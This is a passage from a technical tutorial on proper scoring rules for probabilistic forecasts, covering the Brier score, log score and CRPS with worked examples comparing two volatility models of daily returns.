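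Entropy cancels out of the comparison when two models forecast the same days, but not when they forecast different days. Model A's expected Brier score is 0.1335 on turbulent days and 0.0013 on calm days, although its forecasts are perfect on both. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores from different sets of situations. A model tested in a quiet year can easily have a better average score than a superior model tested in a crisis.

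The split also shows where proper rules come from. The Brier entropy $q(1-q)$, plotted against the true probability $q$, forms an arch. Someone who always states $p$ has an expected score that is linear in $q$, and this line is tangent to the arch at $q=p$. The tangent never lies below the arch, which is the propriety inequality, and the vertical gap between them is the divergence. Any other concave curve, meaning one that never bends upwards, also yields a proper rule through its tangents, so there are infinitely many proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery proved the general version for whole distributions.

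### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

A model can have a high excess score because its stated probabilities are wrong, or because it gives the same forecast on days that are actually different. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these causes for the Brier score, and Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, explain how the idea carries over to other scores. It requires two reference forecasts. The recalibrated forecast replaces each stated distribution with the actual distribution of outcomes on the occasions when the model stated it. The constant forecast is the long-run distribution of all outcomes. Then

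$$\text{average score}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

Miscalibration is how much the score would fall if we recalibrated the forecasts. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant forecast. Uncertainty is the constant forecast's score, which is the same for all models.

For a loss of more than 3%, which occurs on 8.0% of all days, the expected values are:

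| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.0062 | 0.0736 | 0.0674 |
| Model B | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0736 | 0.0737 |

Model B forecasts 9.0% instead of 8.0%, a small error that barely worsens its score. Nearly all of its disadvantage comes from its lack of discrimination, which recalibration can't fix because Model B's forecasts contain no information about which days are turbulent. Discrimination still accounts for 83% of the gap between the models under the CRPS, which also includes Model B's errors of shape at other thresholds.

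Estimating the split from data is harder. A GARCH model rarely issues exactly the same distribution twice, so each recalibrated forecast would rest on a single outcome and fit it perfectly. Grouping similar forecasts avoids this, but the result then depends on how they are grouped. For single events, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) gives a method that never produces negative components. It assumes that an event becomes no less frequent as its stated probability rises. Arnold and colleagues extend this to whole distributions by assuming that outcomes tend to be higher when the forecast distribution shifts upwards. This assumption doesn't constrain pure volatility forecasts, because $N(0,9)$ gives more probability than $N(0,1)$ to both large gains and large losses, so neither is an upward shift of the other. For zero-mean volatility models, splitting the Brier score at a few chosen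 loss thresholds is safer.

### Checks that fail when used alone

Many evaluations report *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside, say, a 90% prediction interval. Model B's interval runs from −3.68% to 3.68% every day. It contains almost every calm return but only 78% of turbulent ones. Its overall coverage is 89.0%, so a coverage check would find little wrong. Coverage is also easy to manipulate. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) describes a forecaster who reports an enormous value at risk on 99 days and a tiny one on the hundredth. These forecasts are worthless, yet losses exceed them on 1% of days, which is the intended rate.

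The *probability integral transform* (PIT) checks all coverage levels at once. It is the value $F(y)$ of the predicted cumulative distribution at the outcome. If the forecasts are right, 10% of these values fall below 0.1, 20% below 0.2 and so on, so their histogram is flat. Model B would fail this test in a long sample because its shape is wrong, and its 50% intervals contain 63% of returns. The long-run mixture passes, although it ignores the state just as Model B does. If calm and turbulent days came in random order, the mixture's misses wouldn't cluster, so it would also pass tests for clustering. The mixture and an ideal forecaster that knows the state differ "purely in the information" they use, as *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) puts it for long-run averages and an ideal weather model.

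Gneiting and colleagues found the same problem in the simulation with the ideal and climatological forecasters. They added an "unfocused" forecaster, who mixes the true distribution with a copy shifted randomly up or down, and a forecaster who passes each task to one of three students, each of whom makes a different mistake. Over 10,000 forecasts, all four had essentially flat histograms, and their 90% intervals covered between 89.5% and 90.7% of outcomes. The ideal forecaster had the best log score at 1.41, followed by the forecaster with the students at 1.52, the unfocused forecaster at 1.53 and the climatological forecaster at 1.75. The CRPS gave the same order.

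Interval width, a measure of sharpness, doesn't depend on the outcomes, so a zero-width interval always scores best. Gneiting and colleagues recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration, but they also show that a flat histogram is too weak a form of calibration for this. Their construction works in the simplified market if the forecast is an equal mixture of $N(0,9)$ and $N(0,3)$ on turbulent days and an equal mixture of $N(0,3)$ and $N(0,1)$ on calm days. This forecast is too narrow on turbulent days and too wide on calm ones, but the errors cancel exactly and the histogram is flat, even though the forecast's intervals are narrower on average than the true ones.

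The *interval score* of a 90% interval is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues (2026) note in *An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts* that the score is proper but describes only one part of the distribution. The table gives long-run averages for 90% intervals in the simplified market.

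| Forecast | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90.0% | 6.58 | 8.25 |
| Too narrow in turbulence, too wide in calm | 90.0% | 6.35 | 8.92 |
| Long-run mixture | 90.0% | 7.69 | 10.53 |
| Model B | 89.0% | 7.36 | 10.55 |

Choosing the narrowest forecast with correct coverage would put Model A second. The interval score puts it first.

It may also seem natural to reward a model for the density it gave to the outcome. If the truth is $N(0,\sigma^2)$ and the forecast is $N(0,s^2)$, the expected density at the outcome is

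$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma^2+s^2)}},$$

which rises as $s$ shrinks. On a turbulent day, the true forecast earns 0.094 on average and $N(0,1)$ earns 0.126, so overconfidence pays. One remedy is to subtract a charge for concentration. The *quadratic score*, $-2f(y)+\int f(x)^2\,dx$, does this and is strictly proper. Another is to take the logarithm of the density. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, up to constants, the logarithm is the only smooth function of the density at the outcome that gives a proper score by itself.

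A proper score can become improper if the evaluator rescales it. A *skill score* reports a model's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the reference's own score, and Gneiting and Raftery note that such ratios are generally improper. Suppose an evaluator averages daily Brier skill scores measured against a constant forecast of 8%. Days without a large loss now count far more, because the reference did well on them, and a forecaster gets the best expected score on a turbulent day by stating 0.14% instead of 15.9%. Taking the ratio of two long-run average Brier scores largely avoids the problem. Murphy showed that the gain from misreporting then shrinks to zero as the number of independent forecasts grows.

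### When proper scores agree and when they don't

Propriety doesn't determine the order of two wrong forecasts.

Suppose the chance of losing more than 5% on a turbulent day is 4.8%, and one model forecasts 1% while another forecasts 10%. The Brier score's excess is the squared distance from the true probability, so the first model has the lower excess, 0.0014 against 0.0027. The log score for an event is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, and here the second model has the lower excess, 0.018 nats against 0.038. More data would confirm both rankings. The log score penalizes understating a rare risk more heavily because its entropy curve bends much more sharply near zero than the Brier score's does.

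All strictly proper scoring rules agree on how to rank two forecasters if each issues the correct conditional distribution given what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and possibly more. Holzmann and Eulert show that the better-informed forecaster then has the lower expected score under every such rule, unless the extra information never changes the forecast. Model A and the long-run mixture meet these conditions. Model B doesn't, because its normal shape is wrong even for someone who can't observe the state. It still has a higher expected score than Model A under every strictly proper rule, because Model A is the true distribution.

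How much the extra information improves the score depends on the task, and the theorem doesn't quantify it. Holzmann and Eulert simulated returns from a GARCH(1,1) model and forecast their quantiles with and without knowledge of recent returns. They used a version of the quantile score that, for correct forecasts, equals the average loss on days when losses exceed the value at risk. For the one-day 1% quantile, knowing recent returns reduced the score by 31%, from 3.63 to 2.51. For the 20% quantile, the reduction was only 4%. At a horizon of 66 trading days, the reduction was 2% even for the 1% quantile, too small to distinguish from chance in 100,000 simulated observations.

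According to Patton's *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (2020), the guarantee requires that the forecasters' information be nested, as in Holzmann and Eulert's comparison, that their models be correctly specified, and that their parameters be free of estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the choice of proper score. For forecasts of the mean alone, *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) shows that nested information isn't always necessary. Real forecasters can rarely rely on the guarantee, because they estimate their models from limited data and seldom know the right specification.

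Patton demonstrated this with simulated daily returns that had GARCH volatility and a long left tail. One forecaster issued a normal distribution with a variance estimated from the past 100 days. The other used the past 100 returns as the distribution, which allows for skewness but is noisier. He scored both with strictly proper versions of the CRPS that weight parts of the outcome range differently. The normal forecast scored better when both tails had equal weight, but worse when most of the weight was on the left tail.

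He also compared quantile forecasts from two people with different information about returns. One knew the small predictable part of the mean but treated volatility as constant, and the other knew the volatility but not the mean. For the 5% quantile, the one who knew the volatility did better under every loss function in the family he tried. For the 25% quantile, the better forecast depended on the loss function, even though all the loss functions were consistent for that quantile.

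Patton concludes that evaluators should announce the specific score in advance. Gneiting's advice was less strict, since it also let them name only the feature they wanted forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel consider disagreement between proper scores unsurprising and unavoidable, because when every available model is wrong, choosing a proper score means deciding which errors matter most for the application.

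## The log score: judging forecasts by likelihood

The *log score* of a predictive distribution with density $f$ is minus the logarithm of its density at the outcome:

$$\text{LogS}(f,y)=-\log f(y).$$

The log score gives a lower penalty when the forecast density is higher at the value that occurred. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*. Meteorologists often call it the ignorance score and tend to use base 2, which gives the score in bits. One nat is 1.44 bits. The sum of the log scores over a test period is the negative predictive log-likelihood.

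Models A and B had the same absolute error for the −4% return, but their log scores differ. On a turbulent day, Model A's density at −4% is 0.0547 and Model B's is 0.0360, so their log scores are 2.91 and 3.32. If the return that day were −1% instead, Model B would have the better score, at 1.82 against 2.07 for Model A. Model B scores better on 38% of days, so the models have to be compared on their average scores.

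### The excess score

Let $g$ be the true density. The expected log score of $f$ minus that of $g$ is

$$E_g\big[-\log f(Y)\big]-E_g\big[-\log g(Y)\big]=\int g(y)\log\frac{g(y)}{f(y)}\,dy .$$

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the true density and the forecast density at the outcome. It is never negative, because $\log u\le u-1$ for every positive $u$, and therefore

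$$\int g\log\frac{f}{g}\,dy\;\le\;\int g\Big(\frac fg-1\Big)dy\;\le\;1-1=0 .$$

Changing the sign gives the result. The two sides of $\log u\le u-1$ are equal only at $u=1$, so the divergence is zero only when $f$ and $g$ coincide. This makes the log score strictly proper.

### Width and error in the normal case

For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log score is

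$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi)+\log\sigma+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Leutbecher and Baran (2024), in *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score*, call the part of the score that depends only on the forecast's width the sharpness term and the squared standardised error the reliability term. A forecaster can always lower $\log\sigma$ by claiming more certainty, but the same errors then produce a larger reliability term.

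Suppose the mean is right, the true standard deviation is $\sigma$ and the forecast states $s$. The excess score is

$$\log\frac s\sigma+\frac{\sigma^2}{2s^2}-\frac12 ,$$

which is lowest at $s=\sigma$. The table shows how the two terms change, in nats, compared with the true forecast.

| Stated standard deviation | Width term | Error term | Excess score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the truth | −1.10 | +4.00 | 2.90 |
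| Half the truth | −0.69 | +1.50 | 0.81 |
| The truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twice the truth | +0.69 | −0.38 | 0.32 |
| Three times the truth | +1.10 | −0.44 | 0.65 |
| Ten times the truth | +2.30 | −0.50 | 1.81 |

Widening a forecast beyond the true spread lowers the expected error term by at most half a nat, so needless width always worsens the expected score, though the penalty grows slowly. Overconfidence is penalized far more heavily. Forecasting $N(0,1)$ on a turbulent day adds an average of 2.90 nats, while forecasting $N(0,9)$ on a calm day adds 0.65. When the forecast is normal, the squared error also makes the average score sensitive to outliers.

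### Models A and B over 20 days

Model A's variance is correct every day, so its squared standardised error averages 1 and its error term averages 0.5. Its width term is $\log 1=0$ on calm days and $\log 3=1.099$ on turbulent days, an average of 0.549. Adding the constant $\tfrac12\log(2\pi)=0.919$ gives 1.968 nats a day. This is the entropy of the task, and no forecast based only on the day's state can do better in the long run.

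Model B's error term also averages 0.5, because the long-run average squared return is 5, which equals its forecast variance. Its width term is $\log\sqrt5=0.805$ every day, which gives a total of 2.224. Since the two models have the same average error term, the entire gap of 0.255 nats comes from the width term. Model A's forecasts are narrower on average when width is measured on the log scale.

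Over 20 days, the expected gap in total score is 5.1 nats, so Model A will typically give the observed returns a joint density about $e^{5.1} \approx 165$ times as high as Model B does, although chance can make the ratio for any particular 20 days much larger or smaller. The typical daily ratio is $e^{0.255}=1.29$. Both ratios are geometric averages because the score averages logarithms. The daily gap is 0.37 bits, where one bit means twice the density. *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (2020) gives the example of a 3-bit advantage, which means $2^3=8$ times the density.

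*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) also describes a betting interpretation. Suppose a bookmaker offers fair odds based on Model B, and a gambler spreads all their wealth over the possible outcomes in proportion to Model A's probabilities. Each day, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by Model A's probability for the actual outcome divided by Model B's. Over a typical 20 days, $1 would grow to about $165.

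Bayesians use the ratio to measure evidence. When both models are fully specified, the difference in their total log scores is the logarithm of the *Bayes factor*, the number by which the data multiply the prior odds of one model against the other. Gneiting and Raftery trace this observation to the statistician I. J. Good, who called the log Bayes factor the weight of evidence. Someone who began with even odds would put the probability of Model A at 99.4% after a typical 20 days.

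### From one day to a whole series

Multiplying the daily densities gives a joint density even when the days depend on each other. By the definition of conditional density,

$$f(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} f(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

so the one-step log scores add up to the log score of the entire path. In a GARCH model, for instance, today's shock changes tomorrow's variance, and each one-step forecast already takes account of that. The rule doesn't cover five forecasts that a model issues today for the next five days. Adding their log scores treats the five days as independent.

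If the model has unknown parameters, a Bayesian forecaster averages each day's density over the parameter values, weighting each value by its probability given the earlier data. The product of these one-step densities is the model's integrated likelihood, a result Gneiting and Raftery credit to Philip Dawid.

Likelihood also matters for testing which of two fully specified models generated the data. If a tester fixes how often they may wrongly reject the first model, no test is more likely to detect the second, when it is true, than the test based on the likelihood ratio (the Neyman–Pearson lemma, 1933). The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between the models' total log scores, so no other score can provide a more powerful test in this setting.

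*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) examined how much of this advantage remains in practice. Its simulations compared a normal distribution with a fat-tailed Student's *t* distribution of the same variance, using the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average score gap by an estimate of its noise. With the log score, the test's power came close to the theoretical limit. It fell slightly short partly because the test has to estimate its rejection threshold from the data. The test was also much more powerful with the log score than with scores focused on the extreme left tail.

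The lemma assumes that one of the two models is true. Small departures from this assumption reduce power only slightly, but we can't use the lemma to decide which of two badly wrong models is more useful.

### Changing the scale of the outcome

Suppose we measure the outcome on a new scale, $y^*=\phi(y)$, where $\phi$ is smooth and one-to-one. The forecast density on the new scale is

$$f^*(y^*)=f(y)\left|\frac{dy}{dy^*}\right| .$$

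The last factor, the *Jacobian*, accounts for how the transformation stretches or compresses the scale. It is the same for every forecast, so it cancels when we subtract one log score from another. If we write returns as decimals instead of percentages, every density becomes 100 times as high and every log score falls by 4.605. Model A's average becomes −2.637 and Model B's −2.381, but the gap is still 0.255. Because a change of units can change the sign of a log score, a negative score has no special meaning.

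Omitting the Jacobian can invalidate a comparison between models that forecast on different scales. Suppose one model forecasts sales and another forecasts the logarithm of sales. If 1,000 units are sold, the density of log sales is 1,000 times the corresponding density of sales, so omitting the Jacobian would give the second model a spurious advantage of 6.9 nats.

The CRPS doesn't have this invariance. Du compared two forecasts of wind speed before and after cubing the variable, since wind power depends on the cube of the speed. For some outcomes, one forecast had the better CRPS on the speed scale and the other did on the power scale. Du regards this as a contradiction, because the forecasts contain the same information on both scales. But a grid operator whose costs are proportional to the error in power has a reason to judge forecasts on the power scale.

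### The argument over locality

The log score is *local*, meaning that it depends only on the forecast's density at the outcome. José Bernardo proved in 1979 that, under regularity conditions, only the logarithm makes a local score proper.

A short argument shows why. Suppose the penalty is $s(f(y))$ for some smooth function $s$, and the forecaster issues the true density $g$. Moving a tiny amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from near $a$ to near $b$ changes the expected penalty by

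$$\varepsilon\,\big[g(b)\,s'(g(b))-g(a)\,s'(g(a))\big].$$

If $g$ is the best forecast, this must be zero for every $a$ and $b$, so $u\,s'(u)$ must be the same constant for every density value $u$. The only functions that satisfy this are $s(u)=-c\log u$ plus a constant. Waghmare and Ziegel describe other local scores, but these also depend on the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome.

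Bernardo thought a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they give to a small interval around the true value. Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable, because a local score does not reward probability placed near the true value but outside that interval. Suppose the return is −4%. One forecast spread its probability evenly between −5% and −3%. Another put 10% of its probability evenly between −4.1% and −3.9%, and the other 90% around a gain of 10%. Both have a density of 0.5 per percentage point at −4%, so both have a log score of 0.69, although the second forecast would have led a risk manager to expect a large profit.

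This example is a much weaker objection when scores are averaged over many days. Someone who keeps issuing the second forecast when the first is right will usually see outcomes fall outside the narrow interval, and the penalties will be severe. The objection is stronger when there are few outcomes or when every available model is wrong.

Du replies that giving credit for the rest of the distribution can favour the wrong forecast. A forecast's CRPS is lowest when the outcome is at its median, even if the forecast gives almost no probability to values near the median. In Du's example, two forecasts have the same two-peaked shape but different centres. The first can have the better CRPS even when the outcome falls in the gap between its peaks and on one of the second forecast's peaks. Gneiting and Raftery, by contrast, think sensitivity to distance is particularly desirable for forecasts with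 several peaks.

*Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2016) calls the choice between locality and sensitivity to distance "ultimately subjective". Locality is hardly a drawback for someone who wants to know which model explains the data better, but it matters more to someone whose losses depend on how far the outcome was from what they prepared for.

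### In-sample likelihood, AIC and BIC

Statistical software usually reports an in-sample likelihood, which overstates how well the model predicts new data. In large samples, an unnecessary parameter on average raises the in-sample log-likelihood by about half a nat and lowers the log-likelihood of an equally large fresh sample by the same amount.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for both effects by charging one nat per parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges $\tfrac12\log T$, or 2.76 nats for 250 observations. (Software normally reports both criteria multiplied by two.)

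BIC's penalty has a forecasting interpretation. If a forecaster re-estimates a parameter every day, estimation error worsens the log score by about $1/(2t)$ nats on day $t$, when there are roughly $t$ earlier observations. Over $T$ days these losses add up to about $\tfrac12\log T$. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Dawid showed that the ratio of the BIC score to the total of such one-step log scores approaches 1 in the long run.

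Neither criterion can replace a test on later data, since both assume that the future will resemble the sample. A GARCH model fitted to quiet years could have an excellent AIC and then forecast badly in a crisis. When the data have no time order, researchers can use leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each observation with a model fitted to all the others. *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* uses this method alongside the log score. It doesn't suit daily returns, because the model would be fitted to returns from after the day it forecasts.

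### Zeros, point masses and rounded data

If a forecast gives zero density to the value that occurs, its log score is infinite. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly between −3.9% and 3.9% gets the same infinite score for a return of −4% as for −40%. One such day makes the average score infinite, however long the test period. Deleting those days afterwards would hide the model's worst failures.

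A better remedy is to mix a small share of a wide distribution into each forecast before the test. If the long-run distribution makes up 1% of the mixture, the penalty is at most $\log 100=4.6$ nats more than the long-run forecast's. Mixing raises the original forecast's penalty by at most about 0.01 nats on any day.

Some forecasts put a positive probability, called a *point mass*, on a single value. Rainfall forecasts do this for zero, because many days are completely dry. We can't compare a point mass directly with a density, because only the density depends on the units of measurement. Suppose one model gives a 60% probability to no rain, while another has only a continuous density, which is 0.2 per millimetre at zero. On a dry day, the first model looks better in millimetres, with 0.6 against 0.2, but the second looks better in centimetres, where its density is 2.

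If every rainfall model has a point mass at zero, meaning a positive probability of no rain, the log score can use that probability on dry days and the density on wet days. Otherwise, a score based on cumulative probabilities, such as the CRPS, is simpler. The software described in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) allows a point mass for the generalised Pareto distribution, a model of extreme values, but only for the CRPS.

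Rounding causes the opposite problem, because it lets forecasters exploit the score. If a data provider rounds returns to the nearest 0.01%, a forecaster can replace a smooth density with narrow spikes at the possible recorded values. Spikes that are one hundredth as wide as the gap between values raise the density there by a factor of 100. The gain of 4.6 nats a day is 18 times the gap between Models A and B, yet the forecast contains no new information about returns. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem came up in a 2005 forecasting competition, the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge. The solution is to score the probability of the whole rounding interval. For a recorded return $y$ and a rounding step $\delta$, the score becomes

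$$-\log\big[F(y+\delta/2)-F(y-\delta/2)\big],$$

and the spikes no longer help.

### Scoring an ensemble

Many models produce an ensemble of simulated outcomes instead of a formula for the density. To compute a log score, the evaluator has to turn the draws $X_1,\dots,X_m$ into a density. One way is *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bell curve on each draw and averages the curves:

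$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{mh}\sum_{i=1}^{m}K\!\left(\frac{x-X_i}{h}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the shape of the curve, and the *bandwidth* $h$ is its width. If the bandwidth is too small, outcomes that fall between draws get almost no density. If it is too large, the estimate is wider than the forecast. A common rule sets $h$ to 1.06 times the standard deviation of the draws, divided by $m^{1/5}$. With 50 draws from Model A's forecast for a turbulent day, the bandwidth would be about 1.45, and the scored density would have a standard deviation of about 3.33 instead of 3.

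Liang and Du (2026), in *Amortized Bandwidth Learning for Kernel Density Estimation under Logarithmic Score*, trained a small neural network to choose the bandwidth that minimises the expected log score. They compared it with three standard rules on samples from a normal distribution, using 30,000 samples of each size, and the network's bandwidths gave the best average score at every size. The standard rules did poorly on very small samples, probably because they can give a tiny bandwidth when the draws happen to cluster. During training, rare outcomes far from the draws push the learned bandwidth up, so Liang and Du restricted the densities to a bounded interval in their other experiments.

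Larger ensembles don't entirely remove the difficulty. Krüger and colleagues simulated draws from a known fat-tailed distribution 1,000 times and measured how far each estimated density was from the true one. Under the log score, the quality of the kernel estimates varied widely between repetitions, even with large ensembles. It varied less under the CRPS, which can also use the raw draws without smoothing.

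They recommend avoiding simulated outcomes where possible. A Bayesian volatility model, for example, first draws a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and then a return from $N(0,\sigma_i^2)$. The evaluator can skip the second step and average the normal densities for all the $\sigma_i$. Under the log score, averaging over 50 draws of $\sigma_i$ typically approximated the predictive density better than a kernel estimate from 20,000 simulated returns. The method needs a formula for the outcome's density given the parameters, which complicated simulation models may not have.

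Another shortcut is to fit a normal distribution to the ensemble's mean and variance. This gives the same rankings as applying the Dawid–Sebastiani score to the draws, so the shape of the draws' distribution again doesn't affect them.

The number of ensemble members also affects this score. Leutbecher and Baran calculated the expected penalty when $n$ members are drawn from the true normal distribution and the evaluator estimates the mean and variance from them. For a single variable, the penalty is about $1/n$ nats in large ensembles and more than that in small ones. With eight members, their exact formula gives a perfect forecast an expected penalty of 0.21 nats, which is most of the gap between Models A and B.

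They also derived a *fair* log score that removes this effect on average. For one variable, it multiplies the squared standardised error by $(n-3)/(n-1)$ and adds a correction that depends only on $n$. They tested a version for several variables on European weather forecasts from autumn 2023, using between 8 and 100 members. The ordinary scores improved considerably as the ensembles grew, while the fair scores hardly changed, even though the weather variables were only approximately normal. The fair score estimates how an infinitely large ensemble would perform, so it suits comparing the underlying models, while the ordinary score is more relevant to someone who will receive only eight members.

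## The CRPS: judging forecasts by their cumulative distribution

Many forecasts don't come with the density that the log score needs. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) instead uses the cumulative distribution $F$, which every forecast has, even an ensemble or a single number. The score goes back to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler, and Waghmare and Ziegel call it the most popular score in meteorology for real-valued quantities.

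### Brier scores at every threshold

For any threshold $x$, the forecast gives a probability $F(x)$ that the outcome will be at most $x$. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores of these probabilities over all thresholds:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx .$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}$ equals 1 if $y\le x$ and 0 otherwise, so as $x$ increases, it steps from 0 to 1 at the outcome $y$. Suppose the return on a calm day is 0.5%. The table shows the Brier scores of Models A and B at five thresholds.

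| Threshold | −2% | −1% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Model B | 0.034 | 0.107 | 0.250 | 0.107 | 0.034 |

The models tie at zero, where both give a probability of one half. Model B does worse everywhere else because it gives too much probability to large moves. Over all thresholds, the scores add up to 0.33 for Model A and 0.57 for Model B. The absolute error is 0.5 for both.

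The word "ranked" comes from an older score for ordered categories. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library, explains that score with an example in which the third of three categories occurs. One forecaster was certain of the first category and another was certain of the second. The two forecasts tie if we score each category separately, although the second was closer. If we score the cumulative probabilities instead, the first forecast gets a penalty of 2 because it is wrong at two boundaries between categories, and the second gets a penalty of 1 because it is wrong at only one. The CRPS extends this score to continuous outcomes.

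Its propriety follows from that of the Brier score. If the true distribution is $G$, adding up the expected Brier scores over all thresholds gives

$$E\big[\text{CRPS}(F,Y)\big]=\int G(x)\big(1-G(x)\big)dx+\int\big(F(x)-G(x)\big)^2dx .$$

The last integral is the excess score. It is zero only when $F=G$, so the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

### Quantile losses at every level

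The same score also comes from the quantile score, which forecasters often call the *pinball loss*. For a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\alpha$, it is

$$\rho_\alpha(q,y)=\big(\mathbf 1\{y\le q\}-\alpha\big)(q-y).$$

Let $q_\alpha$ be the forecast's quantile at level $\alpha$. When $q_\alpha$ is above the outcome, the loss is $(1-\alpha)(q_\alpha-y)$. The distance $q_\alpha-y$ is the length of the range of thresholds between the two values, and a threshold $x$ lies below $q_\alpha$ when $F(x)<\alpha$. Integrating over levels first and then over thresholds gives

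$$\int_{F(y)}^{1}(1-\alpha)(q_\alpha-y)\,d\alpha=\int_y^\infty\!\int_{F(x)}^1(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha\,dx=\tfrac12\int_y^\infty\big(1-F(x)\big)^2dx .$$

The quantiles below the outcome contribute $\tfrac12\int_{-\infty}^yF(x)^2dx$ in the same way. Together these are half of the CRPS, so

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1\rho_\alpha(q_\alpha,y)\,d\alpha .$$

The factor of 2 is easy to lose. scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts*, for example, lists this form without it, which would halve the score.

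Twice the pinball loss at the 50% level is the absolute error of the median, so MAE uses only one level of the distribution. The CRPS averages twice the pinball loss over all levels, and the levels near 1% that determine value at risk make up only a small part of that average.

### Distance to the outcome minus half the spread

The third form needs neither thresholds nor quantiles. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast, then

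$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'| .$$

To see why, note that the distance between two numbers is the length of the range of thresholds that separate them. Write $I$ for $\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}$. A threshold $x$ separates $X$ from $y$ with probability $F+I-2FI$, and it separates $X$ from $X'$ with probability $2F(1-F)$. Since $I^2=I$,

$$E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|=\int\big(F+I-2FI-F+F^2\big)dx=\int(F-I)^2dx .$$

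The first term measures how far the forecast's draws fall from the outcome, but it isn't a proper score on its own. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median, so a forecaster would do best to put all the probability there. On a calm day, the true forecast $N(0,1)$ would have an expected penalty of 1.13, while a forecast that puts all its probability on zero would have 0.80. Subtracting half the expected distance between two draws lowers the true forecast's penalty to 0.56 and leaves the other at 0.80.

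The weight of one half is also essential. If it were one quarter, the best normal forecast on a calm day would have a standard deviation of 0.38 instead of 1. If it were one, a forecaster could lower the expected score without limit by widening the forecast.

Zamo and Naveau (2017), in *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information*, warn about a less obvious form of the same mistake. Other researchers had proposed replacing the square with an absolute value in a related score for ordered categories, to remove a bias in small ensembles. The same change to the CRPS would leave only $E|X-y|$, so the best-scoring ensemble would have every member at the median.

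The distance form also extends to several outcomes at once, such as the returns on five consecutive days. Replacing the absolute differences with straight-line distances between vectors gives the *energy score*.

### The formula for normal forecasts

For a normal forecast, let $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$ be the standardised error, $\varphi$ the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The expected distance to the outcome is $\sigma[z(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)]$, and half the expected distance between two draws is $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$. Therefore

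$$\text{CRPS}\big(N(\mu,\sigma^2),y\big)=\sigma\left[z\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big)+2\varphi(z)-\frac1{\sqrt\pi}\right].$$

For the calm return of 0.5%, Model A has $z=0.5$, and the formula gives

$$0.191+0.704-0.564=0.331 .$$

For Model B, $z=0.224$ and the bracketed term is 0.254. Multiplying that term by the model's standard deviation of 2.236 gives a CRPS of 0.567. For a return of −4% on a turbulent day, the CRPS is 2.56 for Model A and 2.80 for Model B.

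The distance form makes the long-run averages easy to calculate too. If the outcome follows $N(0,\sigma^2)$ and the forecast is $N(0,s^2)$, then $X-Y$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2+s^2$, and the expected CRPS is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(\sigma^2+s^2)}{\pi}}-\frac{s}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

For a correct forecast, this reduces to $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, or $0.564\,\sigma$. Averaged over calm and turbulent days, Model A scores 1.128 and Model B 1.208, which is 7% higher.

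Formulas also exist for many other distributions. The software in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* covers Student's *t*, the gamma, the Poisson and mixtures of normals, among others.

### Practical strengths

The Brier scores inside the integral have no units, and the thresholds have the units of the outcome, so the CRPS does too. Model A's average is 1.128 percentage points, which a reader can compare directly with its MAE of 1.596. Writing returns as decimals divides every score by 100 and changes no ranking. (The units also make the score depend on scale, so periods with large errors tend to dominate an average.)

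The CRPS stays finite in cases where the log score is infinite. The forecast that spread its probability evenly between −3.9% and 3.9% had an infinite log score for returns of both −4% and −40%, but its CRPS is 2.7 for −4% and 38.7 for −40%.

The CRPS can also score forecasts with point masses. Suppose that, of the two rainfall forecasts whose order on a dry day depended on the units, one is an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 millimetres, and the other gives a 60% probability to no rain and spreads the remaining 40% over the same exponential distribution. On a dry day, their scores are 2.5 and 0.4 millimetres, or 0.25 and 0.04 centimetres, so the forecast with the point mass scores better in both units.

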